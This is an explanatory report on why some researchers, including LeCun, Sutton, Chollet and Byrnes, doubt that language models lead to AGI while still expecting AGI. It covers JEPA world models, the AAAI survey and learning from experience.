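# Why some researchers who think large language models are a dead end still expect artificial general intelligence

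## What the claim about language models denies, and what it leaves open

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. Much of the AI industry has bet that language models will grow into AGI, given enough data, computing power and training.

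Some prominent researchers reject that bet and still expect AGI. They include Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; François Chollet, who devised a well-known series of puzzle tests for AI; and Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety. They disagree about what is wrong with language models, what should replace them, how long the replacement will take, and how dangerous it will be.

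The combination looks odd at first, because public argument tends to run as if there were only two options: either language models are turning into AGI, or AGI is hype. But "this method will not get there" is a claim about one method, and "machines will get there" is a claim about all the methods people might ever try. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, sets out the idea with buildings and rockets. Engineers can keep finding ways to go higher than a tower and still never reach the moon, until somebody thinks of rockets. (Carlini used to believe that deep neural networks were like the tower. He now objects that in the case of the tower one can point to actual physical laws. Nobody has stated a comparable law for neural networks.)

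Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes a popular argument that language models can never be AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Even if AGI does need a new paradigm, it does not follow that AGI is far off. That depends on how large a change is needed, and "LLMs will not reach AGI" can mean several things that call for changes of very different sizes.

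### How developers make and use a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The model reads a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce the average of

−log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

The loss at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The formula doesn't measure truth or usefulness. The model learns grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning because these help it predict text. The network is nearly always a transformer, a 2017 design in which each position in the text can use information from every earlier position.

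After pretraining, a language model can continue documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which is how they made the chatbots of 2022. Since 2024 they have relied more and more on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In RL with verifiable rewards, the model works on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests.

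Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem and gets four right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each right attempt counts as 0.75 above average and each wrong one as 0.25 below, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. After enough problems, the model tends to write out long chains of intermediate steps and to go back over its mistakes. It still produces one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next word" is a fair description of how a 2026 model writes. But the phrase poorly describes what developers train the model to do, because this part of the training no longer rewards it for matching human text.

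A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. The model can still adapt to its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, it can play an invented card game if the input includes the rules, but not in a new session without them. With continual learning, the model would keep what it learned during use, as a new employee does. Several critics regard the lack of continual learning as the central defect of language models.

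The last component is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A harness might run code the model has written, return the error message, save notes to a file and call the model again. A 2026 "agent" is therefore a language model plus a fair amount of ordinary software.

Critics do not always make clear how much of this they have in mind. In June 2026 a reader complained to Byrnes that, each time Byrnes dismissed language models, the reader had to work out whether he meant to include models with a great deal of varied RL on top. Byrnes replied that he did. He thought RL with verifiable rewards had by then become part of what "LLM" means.

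### Four claims behind one slogan

"LLMs will not reach AGI" can stand for any of these:

| Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone will not reach AGI | The same models with RL, tools and memory |
| Language models with RL and tools will not | Transformers that learn from something else, such as video or robot actions; every other design |
| No transformer will | Other deep networks |
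| No deep network will | Other learning algorithms, symbolic systems, searches for programs |

Hardly anyone now disputes the claim that pretraining alone falls short. The developers of the leading models moved past pure pretraining years ago, so proving the claim only refutes a plan that nobody is following. The reader who questioned Byrnes made much the same complaint, saying that language models plus many RL environments are the default path and that an argument against the models "in their original form" does not address that path.

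The current dispute is about language models with RL and tools. Byrnes thinks that no amount of additional RL with verifiable rewards will be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, and he is confident that LeCun, Sutton, the cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Gary Marcus would say the same. He called them his "strange bedfellows", as they agree on little else. One of the topics in Liron's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* hints at his reasoning. He regards this later training as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their results. Someone who thinks the layer is thick, or growing quickly, will reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

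People often go from a claim about how a model is trained to ruling out transformers altogether, which is a claim about architecture. A commenter on Byrnes's original post distinguished the two. One person may think that a transformer trained to predict language will never be AGI, but that one trained on other data or with another objective could be. Another may think that the transformer is the problem and that a language model with a different architecture would work. These people would fund different research and want different regulations. LeCun, for example, objects to what the network predicts, but he still builds his own systems out of deep networks.

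Few people rule out all deep networks. One version of the claim does not fit in the table because it concerns what people know, not what kind of machine they build. *A Bear Case*, from the time of GPT-4.5, forecasts that none of the currently known ways of improving AI will suffice for AGI, though it expects pretraining to keep yielding progress. The forecast covers all the methods known when it was written, but not ideas published later.

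How much researchers would have to redo depends on which claim is true. Astral Codex Ten lists the field's landmarks: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. If only pretraining falls short, the field has already made the change. If transformers are a dead end, researchers have to go back to a point before 2017 and take a different approach, but they can keep everything they know about training deep networks. If deep networks are a dead end, they have to go back to before 2010 and redo much more. "We need a new paradigm" covers all of these, so the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speaker is asking for an advance as big as the transformer or one as big as deep learning itself.

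### Byrnes's routes, and why he withdrew the word "plateau"

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, does the same by listing possible routes. He asks what the algorithms of "transformative AI" will eventually look like, using that term rather than AGI to mean AI that would radically change the world. He sorts the possibilities into six categories, A to F. Language models fall into A and B, and he places people who believe that scale is all anyone needs in A. C is much broader and includes "lots of possibilities that have never occurred to me". D and E are broader still. The difference between D and E appears to be whether a system counts as a deep neural network, because Byrnes explains his preference for E by noting that human brains have neural networks of a sort, but not "deep" ones.

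He defines an "LLM plateau-ist" as someone who thinks that A and B, and usually C, will level off before they become transformative, and he counts himself as one. He puts low weight on A and B, mostly for theoretical reasons. He also puts low weight on C, but is nervous about that because C is so broad. He gives almost no weight to F. He thinks E is the most likely, and suspects he may be the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who does.

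Two details in Byrnes's post make the position easier to defend than its name suggests. First, he allows that more than one approach may work, so he could be right even if language models kept improving, provided they slowed enough for another approach to get there first. Second, he distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Some people have a theory of what transformative AI requires and think language models are built wrong for it. Others are unimpressed by current models and expect the world to run out of data or computing power before the models get good enough. Better models weaken this second, empirical kind of doubt. They weaken the theoretical kind much less, unless the improvement is in the ability the theorists said was missing.

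In June 2026 Byrnes added a correction, saying that he stood by the post but regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines show no sign of levelling off, yet no one expects one to take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. He said he should have described a school of thought which holds that language models may keep improving at some things indefinitely, but will never be transformative because they will always be bad at other, very important things. He conceded that this could still be called a plateau, in the sense that a chess engine would be stuck at 50% on a test that is half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

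The correction makes the position more accurate but harder to test. Continued progress would disprove a forecast that progress will stall, but a forecast that some important abilities will stay out of reach can be tested only if someone specifies those abilities in advance. Byrnes has never published his full case against language models and does not plan to. He argued in 2023 that if his ideas about their limits were right, spreading them could bring dangerous AI closer. That may be a good reason not to publish it, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. Other critics have explained more of their reasoning, and the rest of this report relies more on their arguments.

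### What counts as general intelligence

The definition of AGI at the head of this section uses both "learn" and "do", and many disagreements come down to which of the two a person cares about. If AGI means what a machine can do, one could build it by training a model on every kind of task that people need, one after another. If it means the ability to learn, such a model might not qualify, however many skills it had. A commenter under Byrnes's post held the second view, arguing that a child is generally intelligent and a calculator is not. Byrnes's term "transformative AI" avoids the problem because it is defined by effects on the world, though it might then include a very powerful but rather narrow machine.

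LeCun dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is not general. In his view, people are good at the things that evolution and upbringing have fitted them for, and they overlook how specialised they are because they rarely meet the problems they cannot think about. He therefore speaks of human-level AI, or of "advanced machine intelligence". Although he calls AGI a meaningless term, his goal is almost the same. He wants machines that match people at understanding the world and planning in it, and he does not think such machines are impossible.

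Most opinion falls into three positions. Some people think language models will be enough to reach AGI when combined with RL, tools and ordinary improvements. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as leaders who have suggested that continued scaling could bring AGI within reach. Others, the subject of the coming sections, think language models will not be enough but something else will. A third group expects no AGI at all, or none within any period worth planning for.

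The line between people who expect another route to AGI and people who expect none is not sharp. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher, told Brodsky that different people mean different things by AGI, and the article reports her view that *if* anyone ever achieves it, deep learning alone will not be the way. That "if" puts her somewhere between the two groups. The writer Sarah Constantin, whom Byrnes discusses, accepts that AGI is possible in principle and denies only that it will come soon and through bigger language models. Byrnes thought her essay, "Why I am not an AI doomer", should have had a different title.

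### The AAAI survey

The most frequently cited evidence that researchers doubt the current path comes from *Future of AI Research*, a report published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a large scientific society. Rossi, then the society's president, chaired the panel of 24 experienced researchers who worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The panel also surveyed the wider community and received 475 responses. Most respondents were academics. Some 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group, so the companies that train the largest models account for at most a small part of the sample. About 20% of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe.

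The panel asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reported that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". On a separate question, 77% prioritized AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI.

The 76% probably covers only some of the 475 participants. AAAI let them choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% (roughly 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31% (roughly 150) chose AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% is a share of those who cared enough about AGI to answer. The panel warned about this bias in its chapter on embodied AI.

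Journalists then reported the result inconsistently. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. Brodsky wrote that most of the researchers surveyed think deep learning alone will not be enough, which is a far stronger claim. Gizmodo reported in *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* that "a panel of hundreds" thinks the field is pursuing AGI the wrong way, but the panel had 24 members and the hundreds were survey respondents. The wording of the survey question does not favor any of these readings. Respondents who answered "unlikely" may have had pretraining in mind, or the whole of deep learning. Some may even have expected current methods to succeed with one good new idea, since the question was about scaling.

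The 76% were not asked whether language models are useful, though looser retellings treat the figure as a verdict that the models are useless. The AAAI report's chapter on reasoning credits them with "impressive advancements" while calling for better guarantees that their reasoning is correct. The 76% also did not say that AGI is impossible. The report's chapter on embodied AI finds "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to embodied agents with human-level performance or beyond, though it also argues that a system cannot learn how to act by passively taking in text or video.

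Some answers suggest what respondents would add. In the AAAI survey, 61.8% said that symbolic techniques, meaning explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning, and 76.9% rated integrating learning with reasoning methods as very important. Many of these sceptics therefore seem to have a hybrid of learning and symbolic methods in mind, though these questions were about reasoning, and different people may have answered the question on AGI.

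The survey's age is a bigger problem for anyone using it now. Respondents answered before the report came out in March 2025. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards was then new enough that the panel listed "large reasoning models" among the research efforts on an open problem. For most respondents, "current AI approaches" meant the models of 2024, so the survey recorded what a mainly academic group expected from those models. No one has asked the same people the same question about the systems released in the following eighteen months.

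## Predictive models of the physical world: Yann LeCun

LeCun proposed his alternative to language models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), before ChatGPT was released. He asked why an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines still drive less reliably after millions of practice runs in simulation. He answered that people have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to their own actions. A learner driver already knows that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, so they don't have to find out by trying.

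This position paper contains no experiments, and LeCun wrote that almost none of its ideas were new. But it contains the design he has worked on ever since and an early version of his case against language models, which he has extended in talks and interviews.

### What LeCun thinks language models lack

His best-known argument compares the amount of text used to train a language model with the amount of visual data a small child has taken in. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, gives the figures from an early version. The training text is 10^13 tokens at about 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which LeCun took to be nearly all the good text on the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. This gives 20 megabytes a second for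 both eyes and about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes over four years, more than 50 times as much as the text.

The result depends heavily on the 10-byte figure. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 LeCun put the child and the language model at about 10^14 bytes each, which implies a flow roughly ten times slower. Other estimates for the optic nerves are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second.

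| Assumed flow from both eyes | Child's total by age four | Compared with 10^14 bytes of text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megabytes a second (LeCun's early figure) | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes | 12 times as much |
| 2 megabytes a second (close to his later figure) | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes | About the same |
| 10 megabits a second | 7 × 10^13 bytes | About 0.7 times as much |
| 1 megabit a second | 7 × 10^12 bytes | About 0.07 times as much |

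So the child may have taken in more data than the model or much less, and we can't tell which by counting bytes. Bytes are a poor measure of content anyway, since an hour of video of an empty room takes up a lot of them. LeCun accepts that video is redundant but considers this an advantage, because a network can learn by predicting one part of its data from another only if the parts are related.

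The part of LeCun's argument that survives is about the kind of data. In 2022 he wrote that much common-sense knowledge does not appear in any text, because people get it from dealing with physical things. Blind children are an obvious difficulty for an argument about vision, and in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* he said that for them "it's touch". That reply is reasonable, but touch probably carries less data than sight, so it again moves the argument away from quantity. The argument is also about training on text alone, while developers now train many leading models on images as well.

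In talks since 2023 LeCun has also argued that errors compound. If a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, and the errors are independent, then the chance that an answer of n tokens contains no error is

(1 − e)^n.

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Cutting e to 0.1% raises the chance for a 1,000-token answer to 37%, but a 10,000-token answer is correct only about 0.004% of the time.

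The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that no mistake can be undone. Suppose instead that a model that has made a mistake has a probability r of correcting it at each later token. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it contains no uncorrected mistake then approaches r / (r + e) rather than zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that is 91%. Reasoning models do go back over their mistakes, and a harness that runs their code helps them find more. The original formula still applies where nobody can detect the error, or where the error does its damage immediately. It also applies to LeCun's own systems, which predict several steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in as the next input.

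He also objects that language models have no persistent memory. A model's weights do stay fixed during use, and notes saved to a file are a limited substitute for learning. So far, though, this objection does little to support his alternative, because the best-known robot system built on his ideas also runs with fixed weights, and he called the workings of the memory module in his 2022 design "somewhat fuzzy". *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, mentions attempts from the same year to build world models that keep updating while they plan.

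LeCun's objection closest to his own proposal is that language models cannot plan by predicting the results of actions. In a talk reported by Columbia Engineering, he said that many animals can plan down to the most basic level and language models can't. In 2022 he had gone further, writing that giving such a model a goal on the fly was "essentially impossible". That claim has not held up, since anyone who types a task into a coding agent is doing it. A reasoning model can also write out several approaches and drop the worse ones. But it has no separate component that predicts the next situation from the current one and a possible action, which would let a planner try out hundreds of actions before choosing one.

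This may not matter much for software, because an agent can run the code, look at the result and undo it, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks, though he overstates it. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling language models "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an article sympathetic to world models, acknowledges that language models can interpret images and carry out tasks with several steps. It makes the narrower criticism that a model may describe what ought to happen without reliably predicting what will.

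### How a JEPA learns to predict

The obvious way to build a world model is to train a network to predict the next frames of a video. Early attempts produced blurry pictures. Suppose a car is coming to a fork, and in the training videos half the cars turn left and half turn right. A network that has to output one picture makes the smallest average error by drawing a faint car on both roads. A language model avoids this problem by assigning probabilities to "left" and "right", but nobody can list every possible next image to assign each one a probability.

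LeCun's solution is not to predict the picture at all. His joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts an abstract representation of the missing or future data. Training goes like this:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the part of the video that the system can see, x, into a set of numbers s_x. Researchers call these numbers a representation or an embedding.
2. An encoder turns the hidden or later part, y, into its own representation, s_y.
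3. A predictor takes s_x and guesses s_y. It may also use an extra variable z for whatever x can't reveal, such as which way the car will turn.
4. The training program measures the distance between the guess and s_y, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, training reduces D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)), where D measures distance. The encoder can keep the car's position and speed and omit the roadside trees, whose leaves move in ways nobody could predict.

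But the encoder can also leave out everything. If it turns every video into (0, 0, 0), the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing, a failure known as collapse. One remedy is to show the network mismatched pairs and train it to tell them from real ones, but LeCun thought the number of pairs needed could grow exponentially with the size of the representation. He preferred to add terms to the loss that force the representation to carry information. In VICReg, a method he developed with Adrien Bardes and Jean Ponce, one term penalises any component that hardly varies between examples. Another penalises components that vary together, so that the network can't satisfy the first requirement by copying one number many times. LeCun also wanted z to hold as little information as possible, because otherwise the predictor could get the answer from z and ignore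 x.

*LeJEPA* (2025), which LeCun wrote with Randall Balestriero, replaced several such tricks with a single term called SIGReg. This term pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that is densest at the centre and spreads equally in every direction. A cloud of that shape can't have shrunk to a single point. Balestriero and LeCun offered a proof that it also gives the lowest worst-case error on later tasks. They tested the method on more than 60 network designs, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, and reported that it matched the best existing methods.

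The proof may not explain the results. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, found that SIGReg does not reach its target in practice. In an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction, but another part of LeJEPA's loss ties the two together. Their replacement does not require this independence. On ImageNet-1k, a standard set of labelled photographs, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. These findings count against the theory but are fairly encouraging for the programme, since there now seems to be more than one way to prevent collapse.

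### From predicting to acting

A world model only predicts, so something else has to choose actions. In the 2022 design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores each state, with low scores for good outcomes. The actor changes the sequence until it finds one with a low total score. The system carries out the first action, then estimates the state of the world again and repeats the process. Another module provides short-term memory, and a sixth sets up the others for the task.

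Control engineers have planned in roughly this way since the 1950s, but with models and costs that they wrote themselves. LeCun wants the machine to learn the world model and part of the cost. He also describes how a simpler network could learn to imitate the actions that planning produced and later carry out the skill without searching, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

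The best-known test of these ideas on real robots is *V-JEPA 2* (2025), from Meta. The team first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict the representations of missing parts of videos, using more than a million hours of video and a million images. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate predictor, of about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor received the current frame's representation, the arm's position and the next movement, and learned to predict the next frame's representation. The team gave it no labels for the arm's task or for whether the attempt had succeeded.

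The abstract embedding of one frame is larger than the frame itself, with 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers (about 360,000) compared with about 197,000 colour values. These numbers are meant to be easier to predict and more useful than pixels.

To give the robot a task, the team showed it a photograph of the desired result. The planner generated many random action sequences and used the predictor to estimate the result of each. It kept the sequences whose predicted embeddings were closest to the photograph's, generated similar ones, and repeated this several times. The robot then made the first movement, took a new picture and planned again. Taking a new picture after each movement keeps prediction errors from building up over the task. This is a form of the error correction that the (1 − e)^n argument leaves out.

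The team ran the system on arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data there. It completed between 65% and 80% of tasks that involved picking up an unfamiliar object and putting it somewhere, TuttoTech reports. It was also much faster than planning with generated video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, gives about 16 seconds per action against about 4 minutes, a factor of 15. (TuttoTech says "up to thirty times" faster than Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia.)

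The Meta team adapted Cosmos to the robot data themselves and believed that nobody had reported using it to control a robot before, so a specialist might have got better results from it in the comparison. The speed advantage is less surprising, because a system that doesn't predict pixels has less to compute.

This is very far from general intelligence. The robot moved objects around on a table in front of a fixed camera, with goals given as photographs and movements of at most 13 centimetres at a time, and it still failed on at least a fifth of the pick-and-place tasks. It could not hold a conversation, and none of the tests required it to plan hours ahead. The encoder was also trained on more than sixty times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. Children, unlike the encoder, choose where to look and can touch things, but the gap still counts against the idea that machines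 mainly need more visual data. Increasing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters raised its average score on video and image tests by only about 1.5 points, and training on clips longer than 16 seconds did not improve the score further.

### The work of 2026

Later papers that LeCun co-wrote deal with some of the missing pieces. *LeWorldModel* (2026), published in March, trains the encoder and predictor together, straight from pixels. In V-JEPA 2 the encoder was already frozen when the robot training began, so it could not adjust to what the robot needed. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses LeWorldModel in a robot planner, gives the training loss for an observation o, an action a and the next observation o′ as the average of

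‖P(E(o), g(a)) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E).

Here E is the encoder, g converts the action into numerical form, and P is the predictor. The left-hand term is the prediction error. R is the SIGReg term, which guards against collapse, and λ sets its weight. With only these two terms, the system is much simpler than the earlier recipes.

Planning over longer periods is harder. People travelling to work decide to catch a train, then to walk to the station, and only work out their muscle movements as they go. LeCun proposed in 2022 to stack several JEPAs, with the higher ones making vaguer predictions further ahead. The first item on his list of open questions was whether anyone could build and train such a system from video. *H-JEPA* (2026), which he wrote with Wancong Zhang, Basile Terver, Michael Rabbat and Balestriero, takes up the idea. The top level plans towards the goal, and its predictions become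 subgoals for the level below. But the tests that TuttoTech describes include Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to get through a maze, a much simpler task than getting to work by train.

All these systems can do a narrower range of things than current language models, and by that measure they are further from AGI. LeCun is betting that they learn something language models don't, and that it will matter more as the systems grow. The robot results are some evidence for this in the physical tasks where he expects language models to fail, but we can't infer much from them about whether the same method could lead to systems that can do mathematics, law or programming.

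### Why LeCun expects it to work

LeCun's confidence comes partly from how infants and animals learn. The 2022 paper reproduces a chart by the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux showing when babies usually acquire various concepts. Babies learn that hidden objects still exist before they learn to expect unsupported objects to fall, which fits the idea that they build abstract concepts on top of simpler ones. They learn much of this by watching, since they can do little else in their first months. LeCun suggests that a machine predicting video could follow a similar path. For example, depth is the simplest explanation of how a view changes when the camera moves, and a system that has learned depth can more easily learn that the world contains separate objects.

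This shows that a learner can get common sense from limited experience, but not that a JEPA can. A baby's brain also has whatever evolution built into it, and predicting representations may be only one of several things it does.

His other reason is that he designed every module to be differentiable, meaning that a training program can calculate how a small change in any part would affect the final cost. Deep learning relies on this property, so researchers could train most of the system with methods they already have. His proposal keeps deep learning but changes what networks predict and how they choose actions. However, LeCun warned that the search for good actions might be very difficult in practice, and V-JEPA 2's planner searches without using differentiability, by sampling actions and keeping the best.

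He also points to science, where people often predict well by ignoring detail. In the conversation *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss fluid dynamics, where an engineer may need only the lift and drag on an object. A neural network can learn to predict these at a coarse scale without simulating the flow in detail. Engineers already know which quantities they want in this case, but a JEPA has to learn which information to keep. LeCun's 2022 paper leaves open how it would find the right quantities for planning something like a career or a research project.

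### AMI Labs and the "slow way"

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 after 12 years there. He said at the VivaTech conference in June 2026 that his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), had begun as a research project inside Meta with Mark Zuckerberg's support. Meta became a less favourable place for the project as it turned to catching up with its competitors, and he realised he could raise the money elsewhere. Observer reports that the Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round by a European start-up to that date. Investors included Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a co-founder of the health AI company Nabla, is chief executive. AMI Labs plans to build systems for industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care, and LeCun hopes the same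 approach will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence".

At the same event he conceded that building better language models could be one path, but called it "kind of a slow way". He had sounded more absolute a year earlier. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him saying in May 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI by just scaling up language models: "This is just not going to happen." When Gamble asked him about current models in a 2026 interview, *AI for the Real World*, he answered "Absolutely no".

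Both remarks could be true, because people might reach human-level intelligence by improving today's models step by step even if making them much larger isn't enough. But if LeCun meant the concession seriously, his case now rests on world models being faster, not on language models being a dead end. Whether world models are faster depends on how quickly each approach improves, and arguments about what a next-token predictor can never do would not settle that.

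### Other builders of world models

Many other researchers now work on "world models", but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. LeCun wants a model that lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions. Fei-Fei Li, who founded World Labs in San Francisco, uses a broader definition in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026). She describes models that learn how surfaces are lit, what a garden would look like from a viewpoint nobody has filmed, and how things move when pushed. The appearance of the leaves matters to someone who wants to walk around a virtual garden, but it is a distraction for LeCun's robot.

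Eric Xing's group at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi takes a middle position between them. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes the group's model, which predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then turns the prediction back into video. Producing the video takes extra computing, but people can compare it with what really happens. A JEPA's prediction is harder to check by eye because it is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the encoder. Xing shares LeCun's doubts about learning from text, and says that nobody learns to swim from theory alone. However, PAN 2 still uses language, because it takes its actions as written descriptions.

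General Intuition, a company that trains on recordings of video games, is more concerned with where to get data. Internet video rarely records what a person was trying to do or which control they pressed, whereas game recordings can link actions to their results. According to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*, the company and the research laboratory Kyutai trained a model, MIRA, on 10,000 hours of the car-football game Rocket League. MIRA simulates a four-player match in real time at 20 frames a second and responds to the players' key presses. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition accepts that simulation has limits and that a robot must eventually learn to cope with the real world.

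## Learning from experience: Richard Sutton and David Silver

Richard Sutton also wants machines to have world models, but he expects them to learn by acting, whereas LeCun's systems learn mostly by watching video. Sutton won his Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning. David Silver, his former student, led the development of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. By 2026 both men were running new companies that aim to build machines that learn from their own experience instead of human text.

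### Why Sutton thinks imitation is the wrong start

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, questioned him about language models in September 2025. Sutton's argument in the interview has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. (Sutton takes this from the computer scientist John McCarthy.)
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world.
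3. Without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a model in use can't find out whether it said the right thing.
4. A machine can keep learning during use only if it can find that out. Imitating people therefore gives no base for continual learning.

Sutton says language models lack "ground truth", meaning something a learner can check its beliefs against. A robot can test a prediction that a cup will slide by pushing the cup. A chess program gets the result of each game. A language model learns from records of what people said in various situations, with the implication that it should say the same. Sutton accepts that this lets it predict what a person would say, but he thinks predicting what will happen is a different ability.

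Patel objected that next-token prediction does test predictions, since each predicted token is compared with the real one and the model is adjusted. Sutton replied that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. He added that a model in use is never surprised in a way that matters, because unexpected events don't change it. Patel is right about training, where the text includes both sides of many conversations. But the model's predictions don't affect what comes next in that text, and, as Sutton says, the model doesn't change during use because its weights stay fixed.

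Patel also pointed out that reasoning models drop an approach when they notice it is failing. Sutton did not count this as learning. Yet in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, published five months earlier, Silver and Sutton (2025) had said that an RL algorithm can adapt by any means, including in context. On that view, an agent that reads an error message and changes its plan is learning from experience, although it keeps nothing after the session ends.

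Patel then objected that developers had already added RL, and that the resulting models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a system had a goal, which was to find the proof. But he said mathematics differs from the physical world because a machine can work out the consequences of mathematical assumptions by computing, while it has to learn the consequences of physical actions by observing them.

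Programming falls between the two. An agent can run its code to see whether it works, but has to learn from customers whether they like it. Silver and Sutton had cited coding systems that learn from running their code as an early sign of the shift to experience. So the second step of Sutton's argument describes pretraining well but not later training. The third step still applies to most models in use, because they get no reward for what they do there and don't learn anything lasting from it. That doesn't settle whether developers can add this kind of learning to a language model.

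Patel's main suggestion was to learn from text first and from experience afterwards. RL needs some successes to reward. Suppose a solution takes 20 choices, with ten options each time. A learner that picks at random finds it, on average, once in 10^20 attempts. If imitation raises the chance of a good choice to 90% at each step, the learner succeeds in about 12% of its attempts, and RL can reinforce those successes.

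Sutton answered that what a model learns from text can't serve as prior knowledge unless there is a truth for it to be about. But he also said that people can supply knowledge in reinforcement learning, because the reward can be used to check it. That seems to concede that a model could start from text if developers then added a reward. Nothing in his four steps rules this out, so he has to argue that it turns out badly in practice.

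They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks that children learn a great deal by imitation, while Sutton sees infants waving their hands and trying things out. A child who hears a word has an example of the sound but not of the tongue movements that produce it, and has to find those by trial and error. By contrast, a language model's training text contains exactly the output the model should produce. Sutton said that animals learn by prediction and by trial and error, and never from examples of correct behaviour.

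Patel then brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to begin by copying its elders. Sutton accepted this, but called it a small addition to basic learning. He thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. That claim is the least supported part of his case. His point about infants is a good one, but Patel was asking how people came to do things that squirrels can't, such as building semiconductors.

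### The bitter lesson

Sutton's claim that a human starting point turns out badly in practice comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay he wrote in 2019. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he saw that researchers repeatedly built what they knew about a problem into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power then overtook those systems. The two methods he had in mind were search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained that he does not object to complicated algorithms so long as they improve with computation and not with human input.

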